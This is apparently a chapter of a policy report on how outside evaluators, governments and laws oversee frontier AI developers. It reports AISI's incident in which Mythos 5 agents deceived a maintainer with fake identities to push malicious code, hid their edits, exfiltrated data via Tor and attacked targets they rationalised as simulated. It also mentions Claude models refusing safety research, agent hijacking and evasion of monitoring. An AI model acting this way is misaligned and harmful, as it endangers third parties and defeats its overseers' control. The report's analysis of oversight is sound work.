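The Hugging Face incident somewhat supports this, because the staff who handled the July outage did not know the significance of what colleagues had noticed in May. An evaluator who could read both teams' messages might have connected the May observations to the outage, but one who saw only selected transcripts would first have needed to know that there was something to ask for.

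Tomek Korbak also criticised the programme. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him and two colleagues, accusing them of mishandling confidential information. Korbak said that embedded auditing can work only if auditors really have employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". He has a grievance against OpenAI, but the company's own partner, Transluce, agrees with him about access, writing three days before OpenAI's announcement that its own "is not comparable" to an employee's.

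Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and welcomes that OpenAI acted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

In response to this criticism, OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm things they have learned informally.

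OpenAI is largely right about standards, although AEF-1 gives evaluators a common way to describe their working conditions. Anthropic had said much the same as OpenAI in September. But there were no standards when Altman made his promise either, and Anthropic gave METR much broader access without waiting for them. OpenAI's claim that access will deepen is more plausible, since it and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they have not settled the details.

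Companies also have reasons other than hiding problems to be cautious about giving evaluators access to their messaging systems, which contain personal matters and trade secrets that no safety evaluator needs. OpenAI's protocol includes cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which matter for an evaluator such as METR that now works with both companies. OpenAI could open selected channels, such as those for safety incidents and monitoring, or let evaluators search messages on a secured computer. Either would be a good test of whether OpenAI intends to widen access.

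"Employee-like" is a loose measure of access, because companies restrict what many of their own employees can see. Anthropic's comparison with its risk assessment team is more useful, because an evaluator can ask what that team can access and then check whether its own staff can access the same things.

### Goodfire's unusual role

Goodfire's task at OpenAI differs from that of the other three organisations. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to analyse what happens inside models, in order to monitor training runs, find faults in them and improve alignment. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

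He seems right about the description. An assessor examines what a company has done and reports to someone else, whereas Goodfire is joining the work and reporting mostly to the people it works with. If it helps correct a training run, it will be poorly placed to judge later whether that run was safe. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire's owners value their independence, but Goodfire still has commercial reasons to please OpenAI, which might buy it or hire it again.

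For safety research, though, the arrangement has a clear advantage because Goodfire, unlike most outsiders, can try its methods on a frontier model in training and give the results to people who can change the next run. Its lack of independence does little harm here, because OpenAI can see for itself whether the tools help. More outside groups could usefully work with developers this way during a pause. The public should count them as extra researchers and still expect someone else to check the result.

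### A few organisations on the inside

Embedded evaluators have much more time than earlier visitors. The three Hugging Face investigators had a combined 18 working days at OpenAI, while six Apollo staff working for four months would have roughly 500. Embedded evaluators can return to a question after reading the first batch of evidence and compare the company's statements with its systems' records.

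Outside evaluators need influence over a developer's decisions as well as time and access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the programmes may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about developing frontier models. The gpt-oss review shows that recommendations can change what a developer does, at least when the developer asked for them and could adopt them easily. A recommendation to stop a profitable training run would be much harder to accept. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, so its evaluators can report that it made a bad decision but cannot reverse it.

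An evaluator may also come to depend on the developer that hosts it. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Any organisation in that position has some reason to avoid conflict with the developer, however honest its staff are. Publishing every refused request, as Transluce plans to do, gives the developer a reason to avoid conflict too.

Few people can take part. The METR team at Anthropic and the Apollo team at OpenAI have 12 members in total, equal to about 2 percent of the estimated 600 technical safety researchers working worldwide in 2025. Many of the evaluators also come from the same few organisations, so if METR's methods miss a problem at Anthropic, they may well miss it at OpenAI too.

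A university researcher with a new theory of how models learn to deceive has no obvious way into either programme, because the companies invite organisations they already know, mostly to answer questions that both sides have agreed on. This is a reasonable way to check a safety claim, but it is poorly suited to finding the unexpected ideas that researchers might have time to explore during a long pause. Transluce itself says that embedded assessments cannot replace public research, and supports wider access for others.

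Embedded teams could use their access to run tests for other researchers. For example, Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lets it bring some of its own tests, so a university group could send it a test to run on one of OpenAI's internal models. The group wouldn't need to see the model, but it would need to learn the result, and the agreement forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

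## Who controls what outside researchers may publish

A developer that shows evaluators its internal data usually keeps some control over what they publish about it. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR described its access to the company's research data as unprecedented, but its agreement with Anthropic required it to leave out most of its best evidence.

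### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It relied on the scores Anthropic gave it.

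Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a result that can be graded. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 times or three times the old one.

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025:

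| Analysis | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

At 1.9 times the old speed, Anthropic would have made almost two years' worth of progress in one year, while at 1.1 times its pace would hardly have changed. The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and METR said that most alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Anthropic may also have had a slow period before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

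METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought causes other than AI had played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Someone who saw only the public figures could reasonably estimate anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR settled on a factor of about two, partly because of evidence it could not publish.

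### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing confidential information.

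According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the missing material included METR's analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the acceleration from continuing, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. METR could report that it had not found one, but readers could not see how hard it had looked or what it had ruled out. For anyone deciding whether to pause, this may be a greater loss than details of the past rate, because the urgency of a pause depends on what happens next.

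Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, defended them on X. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa notes that METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

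Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. So even a reader who is certain METR is honest cannot tell whether it weighed the evidence sensibly.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had drawn this distinction six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but does not think they should have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions. She wants reports to include enough evidence for readers to form their own views. She thinks that the Hugging Face report, which she co-wrote, came fairly close to this, although it left out the investigators' prompts and code, and that the Anthropic assessment fell well short.

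### The private report and the public one

METR also reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, and its access to the private version brought details of one estimate into the open. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

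METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version pointed to research going 1.97 times as fast. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two", which was accurate, but few people would have guessed from it how close the estimate was to two.

In its review, METR disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold for automated research and thought the July models might already have crossed it. Cotra went further in November. Based on her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

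METR had been blunter in the spring about Anthropic's February report, which argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence suggested that the model could not do the research in question. It published its original criticism alongside an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had been wrong.

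### The rules compared

METR has worked under very different terms, sometimes with the same company in the same season. Anthropic could edit METR's summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which appeared in Anthropic's report on the model before METR republished it (METR, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication. When METR published its report on four companies, it explained that each company had approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control.

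| Assessment | What the company could do | What the evaluator told readers, or may tell them |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four companies, February to March 2026 | Withhold its own non-public evidence | Where missing evidence mattered to the conclusions |
| METR on Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit the text | That Anthropic had this power and METR approved the final text |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic removed nothing and the conclusions did not change |
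| METR on research acceleration at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December 2026 | Request redactions of non-public information; bar results about internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI refused |

The right to disclose redactions is more valuable than it may look. Suppose that a share d of assessments find something damaging, and that the company removes it with probability c. If the evaluator may not mention redactions, a report with nothing damaging in it could still be hiding something:

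chance of a hidden problem = (d × c) / (d × c + 1 − d)

If d is 20 percent and c is 80 percent, the answer is about 17 percent, so the clean report has hardly reduced the reader's suspicion from the original 20 percent. An honest evaluator who can add that nothing important is missing removes this doubt. In 2025, for example, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had cut from its public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of it had affected the conclusions.

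A warning from METR that something important is missing is harder to interpret. Anthropic may have removed a trade secret that was also good evidence, and METR cannot disclose enough to show whether it did.

Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a stricter limit than redaction. If Transluce finds a serious flaw in such a model, the public may not learn of it until OpenAI releases the model, which might never happen. This rule would matter most during a pause on releases, when every new model would be internal.

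The board committee that hears Transluce's appeals and receives its complete findings partly makes up for this. Appealing to people with authority over the company is better than appealing to the manager who requested the cut. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, and its members could decide to keep an alarming report private.

OpenAI's assessors can also ask the company to confirm what they have learned informally, so that they don't publish rumors as fact. But if assessors could use only what the company had confirmed, OpenAI would have another form of control, because it could delay a finding by answering slowly. They could avoid this by setting a deadline and reporting which requests OpenAI left unanswered.

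These differences would be easier to follow if every evaluator described them using AEF-1, the standard on minimum working conditions that Transluce has adopted for its pilot. An unusual veto would also be easier to spot, though the standard cannot make a company accept better terms.

### Whether METR is independent

Four days after Amodei named METR as a possible embedded evaluator, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR could not do the job. Gyges says METR is not meaningfully independent and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges thinks that presenting METR as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

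*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment from the companies and is funded by donations. But the companies give it access to their models and free credit to use them. At Anthropic, METR used this credit mostly to analyse data. It could probably pay for much of this use itself, since the credit it received for the Hugging Face investigation was worth roughly 0.6 percent of what donors had recently pledged to it. Paying would remove one reason for doubt, but METR would still depend on the companies for access to models they do not sell.

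Personal ties are harder to remove. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to withdraw, and Gyges doubts that METR could meet that standard.

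METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, and its reviews of Anthropic's reports show that it can still criticise the company. The ties might still affect how METR phrases a criticism or which lead it follows first, and no reader could detect that. Few people have the skills for this work, and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies. Evaluators could at least keep staff with close ties to a company off assessments of that company. Bringing in evaluators from other professions would also help, although firms such as Accenture have commercial ties to the companies instead.

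A developer can also influence an assessment by deciding who takes part. OpenAI has good reason to vet Transluce's embedded staff, but vetting could also let it keep out a persistent critic. If Transluce published how many people OpenAI had rejected, and the general reasons, readers could judge whether this was happening.

Gyges's point about staffing has some force. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks provide about 28 person-weeks, which is not much for studying how a whole company does research. Anthropic has since made room for six METR staff, but more staff would not answer the objection about authority, because an evaluator in METR's position can embarrass a company but not compel it to do anything. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic takes part voluntarily and could turn down individual requests for data.

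METR has not always wanted to be an auditor, and it said after its early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude that nobody should regard those pilots as audits. Cotra's essay suggests another reason Gyges's comparison with accountants may not fit. Accountants check claims against settled rules, whereas AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are mostly too vague to verify, and there is no agreed way to measure the danger. She thinks evaluators should focus for now on producing evidence, as scientists do.

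If METR's job is to act as a scientist, its lack of authority over Anthropic matters less, because a scientist does not need the power to punish anyone. Redactions matter more, because a scientist who cannot publish the evidence has little else to offer, whereas a regulator can act on evidence that stays confidential.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

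The three fired researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details.

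Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

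OpenAI replied on October 9 that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) reports that the company also described a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI denied that it had dismissed the researchers over safety concerns or for speaking out. It did not say publicly what they had shared.

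These accounts do not entirely contradict each other. Korbak's job could have included talking to METR, and he could still have told it something he was not allowed to share. Without knowing what he shared, outsiders cannot say whether his dismissal was fair. Either way, anyone at OpenAI who works with an evaluator now knows that misjudging what is confidential might get them fired, and the safest response is to say as little as possible.

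A company could make its staff less afraid to talk to evaluators without giving up its secrets. It could give them a written list of what they may share and promise not to punish anyone for sharing something on it. For anything else, an employee could tell the evaluator that relevant evidence exists and leave the company to decide whether to provide it. If the company refused, the evaluator could publish that fact.

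### Which redactions secrecy can justify

The companies have a serious case for some secrecy. Anthropic considers compute and training information, for example, commercially sensitive, and says that other material could help people with malicious aims. Publishing a training method that doubled the pace of progress would help every rival, including those that had refused to slow down, and could speed up the development that METR was measuring. Without redaction rules, an evaluator would probably also see much less, because companies would show it only what they were willing to have published.

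This argument applies only to information that would help a rival or an attacker. Companies also know many facts that are merely embarrassing, and an evaluator is most useful when it can publish those.

| Information | Who could misuse it | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and detailed compute figures | Rival developers | Redact; publish the conclusion |
| A flaw in monitoring that still works | Attackers, or a misbehaving model | Delay until the company has fixed it, then publish |
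| How much AI speeds up the company's research | Rivals, slightly | Publish, rounded if necessary |
| Broken safety rules or weak evidence in a risk report | Nobody | Publish |
| Methods for making models safer | Rivals, to the public's benefit | Publish, unless they also reveal how to build stronger models |

Anthropic's conduct suggests that the size of the speed-up did not need to stay secret for long. The company left its central estimate out of the public report in August, but by November METR was able to publish a similar estimate of its own and the figure of 1.97. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had commercial reasons to care how such numbers looked, but those reasons do not justify an evaluator withholding them.

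Secrecy about safety methods can do direct harm. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's work mainly from what each publishes, because sharing detailed information privately is socially and legally difficult. Researchers at these companies have told her that they study rivals' papers and risk reports for help with practical problems such as monitoring, but she finds that these documents usually lack the detail they need. A company that redacts how its monitoring works may therefore leave its competitors' models less safe.

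The bottleneck analysis is a difficult case because the same facts would help both rivals and the public. If METR explained exactly why a shortage of chips had not slowed Anthropic down, a competitor might learn how to get round the same shortage, and the public would learn whether the acceleration was likely to continue. Anthropic could justify removing the details, but it has a weaker case for removing all the reasoning. METR might have been able to list the bottlenecks it considered and say how confident it was about each, while leaving out the evidence. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but would accept them if the report could not have been published otherwise.

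Someone outside the company could check whether each cut fits the reason given for it. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic showed METR the five passages it had removed from the public version, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety, and METR checked each one. In the November assessment, the redacted text was METR's own, so a second evaluator would have to check the cuts. That evaluator would need Anthropic's permission to see the evidence, unless a government could demand it. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report.

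## What governments can study and compel

A subpoena would require Anthropic to hand over the evidence that METR had to leave out. Governments can also fine companies and, where the law allows, keep a model off the market. But the best-known government institutes that test frontier models have none of these powers and ask developers for access, much as METR does.

### Public money, secret knowledge and politics

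The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's science department. AISI puts its funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing resources and can award more than £15 million in research grants. The government promised it another £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Few nonprofits could match this, but a frontier developer easily can. If Anthropic's safety work uses about $200 million of computing power in three months, that is more than twice AISI's entire annual budget.

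Governments also know things that they keep secret. Much of the physics and engineering of nuclear weapons is classified, so neither an AI company nor METR can easily judge whether a model's answer on the subject is dangerous. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's warheads, built a program to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency contributed its expertise, and Anthropic reported that the program was right about 96 percent of the time in early tests.

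AISI pays less than the private sector, which is a weakness, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with attracting top technical staff anyway. AISI has recruited leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so the personal ties to developers that critics hold against METR exist in government too.

Public institutes also depend on politicians, who can quickly change an institute's purpose. In February 2025 the UK government renamed AISI from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Four months later the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI has had far less money than AISI. Congress gave it about $10 million for 2024, before it was renamed.

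CAISI has still found serious problems. In 2025 its staff discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining them with a trick for hijacking the agent, an attacker could have taken over that computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI also tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could do without the company's permission because DeepSeek had published their weights. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow planted malicious instructions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The finding may be sound, but readers have reason to ask whether CAISI would publish an equally damaging comparison of American companies.

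For closed models, both institutes rely on agreements with the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model. In the GPT-5.5 case, for example, it could not confirm that OpenAI had fixed the jailbreak. Public bodies may also depend on the companies for money. HM Treasury reports that Britain is putting £100 million into a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and that OpenAI and Anthropic are to give it up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

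AISI can nevertheless use its access to study questions important to a pause. For example, it has tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when a company used them as coding assistants. It confirmed no case of sabotage, but two Claude models often refused to help with the research. If developers plan to have AI do most of their safety work during a pause, someone other than the developer should probably run this kind of test.

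### A public body causes an incident

AISI's July 2026 test incident shows both the value and the danger of government research. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an AI agent tries to break into. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access and without the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 actions, across ten of those runs, that went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations.

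| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These shares are poor estimates of how each model usually behaves, because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left.

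In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

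AISI caught the activity on July 28, when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behaviour had begun on July 25, and AISI had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. It also admitted that it had not told the agents to leave real people alone, and that a faulty prompt had led some of them to believe the task had no permitted solution. Agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt does not explain all of the misbehaviour.

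A company might have made the same mistakes, as OpenAI did that month. AISI differed in how much it volunteered about its own role, and it published a separate study of the model's behaviour in October. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent (AISI, 2026).

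A developer can easily dismiss a model's bad behaviour in a test if the model wrote that everything was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat the behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure anyway. They found similar results in other companies' models, where Anthropic's staff would have had less reason to look.

Anthropic also carried out its own analysis. Both analyses found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they differ on why newer models behaved better. The reason could be better training, or it could be that the newer models more often recognised the test. With only one of the two reports, the public would not know that the question was open.

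AISI was still investigating its own accident, so it had much the same conflict of interest as a company would. It sensibly planned to have METR review the incident independently, although METR also works closely with Anthropic, whose model caused most of the trouble.

### What the law already requires

The European Union has the strongest powers on paper. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers date only from August 2026, so it has little record of using them.

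A code of practice sets out how developers of the riskiest models can comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a new model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. After release, they must give some outside researchers free access to the model, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and must not retaliate against those who follow the rules on testing and disclosure. This is close to the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to it.

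The exception for a failed search could become important because few organisations can do this work. The Act also applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market. If a developer paused releases but kept using new models internally, the Commission's position would be weaker when outsiders most needed its help.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, report on their risk assessments and on how far outside evaluators took part. A company that used no outside evaluators would comply if it disclosed this. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also send the office summaries of the risks from using models internally. The attorney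 general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess critical safety risks when they warn the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger. It does not offer the same protection to employees who warn METR. Employees who fear for their jobs after the dismissals at OpenAI can therefore speak more safely to public bodies, which gives those bodies a practical advantage.

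At the federal level, the main instrument is a promise. On September 29, 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term he now uses for AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

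- Staff monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The accord leaves open the possibility of later laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the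 accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

A voluntary standard can still change what companies do, since all six have now publicly accepted that outsiders should examine their controls. But it can also give a company an easier target than its own promises, as the accord did for OpenAI after Altman pledged employee-like access.

### Who could stop a model under the new proposals

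Amodei's November outline would require both embedded evaluators and testing by agencies or licensed organisations. The evaluators would judge whether the company's safety practices were adequate and confirm that the practices worked as described. Under the wording Lifland quotes, the government could also block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

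Anthropic had earlier circulated a more modest draft in Congress, which Politico published on October 16. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that evaluators would have needed no licence. The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic conceded was "not precise enough". Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Amodei's outline six weeks later was stronger on licensing and blocking models, and it left states freer to go further.

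Under a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Department of Energy would run a testing programme for the most advanced models and could demand a developer's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a model without complying, and fines would start at $1 million a day.

| Law or proposal | Must outsiders test the model? | Who chooses or approves them? | Who can stop a release? |
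|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Signatories must arrange it, with exceptions | The developer; the Commission can also appoint experts | The Commission |
| SB 53 | No | The developer | Nobody under this law |
| White House Accord | Promised, for the company's controls | The developer | The developer |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Evaluators would need no licence | No licensing body | A court, if the risk was imminent and catastrophic |
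| Amodei's outline | Yes | Government agencies would test or license | The government |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Yes | The Department of Energy | The Department of Energy |

The standard of proof may matter more than which official makes the decision. Suppose that delaying a model costs D, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that the delay would prevent it. Then blocking the model is worthwhile if:

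probability of catastrophe > D / L

If the delay costs $5 billion and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, delay is justified once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 0.5 percent. A court would be unlikely to call a risk that small imminent, so under Anthropic's draft it would probably let the model go ahead. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a rule written for emergencies would miss most cases in which delay is justified.

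A low threshold would give officials a lot of discretion, which they might use to punish a company they disliked or protect one they favoured. Amodei therefore wants a well-defined administrative process "to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so poor. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh public dangers against their own profits.

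Licensing has a similar drawback. It could keep out evaluators who lack the skill or depend on the developer, but a hostile administration could also deny a licence to a persistent critic. Several independent licensing bodies, or a right of appeal, would reduce that danger. It is unclear who would run the system in the United States. The White House's legislative framework would create no new regulatory body and would override state AI laws, according to the summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*. Mowshowitz sees room for federal law to override state laws on matters such as deepfakes and content labelling. He opposes an override on frontier AI, or would accept at most one limited to what the federal law already covers.

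### What bank supervisors can do that evaluators cannot

Government examiners have worked inside large banks for decades, and people who want evaluators inside AI companies often cite them as a precedent. The two roles are similar mostly in that both involve working on site. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks under powers that no AI evaluator has.

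| | OCC examiners at a large bank | Evaluators an AI company invites |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | An agreement with the company |
| What they can see | All the bank's affairs; they can question officers under oath | What the agreement allows |
| If they find a serious problem | The OCC can order changes, impose fines and remove executives | They can tell the company and, within limits, the public |
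| Who pays | Fees from all the banks the OCC supervises | Donors, the evaluator's owners or the company |
| Length of stay | Permanent team; its head usually changes about every five years | From a few weeks to an open-ended stay |
| What the public learns | Very little, since examination findings are confidential | A published report, possibly with redactions |

The AI evaluators have the advantage in the last row. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about a warning threshold, while a bank examiner who revealed a similar dispute could be prosecuted. The bank fee system is a better model for AI, because a bank cannot avoid its fees by finding a gentler examiner within the OCC, whereas an AI company can decline to renew an agreement with an evaluator it finds too harsh.

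There is good evidence that examinations affect how banks behave. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied a regulator's 1983 move of a district office from Little Rock to Dallas. Many examiners left, examinations became less frequent, and savings institutions in that district took more risks than similar ones elsewhere.

But examiners can become too close to the banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described a culture in which staff were reluctant to challenge the banks or their own superiors. Some people he interviewed thought supervisors who worked inside a bank came to see things the bank's way.

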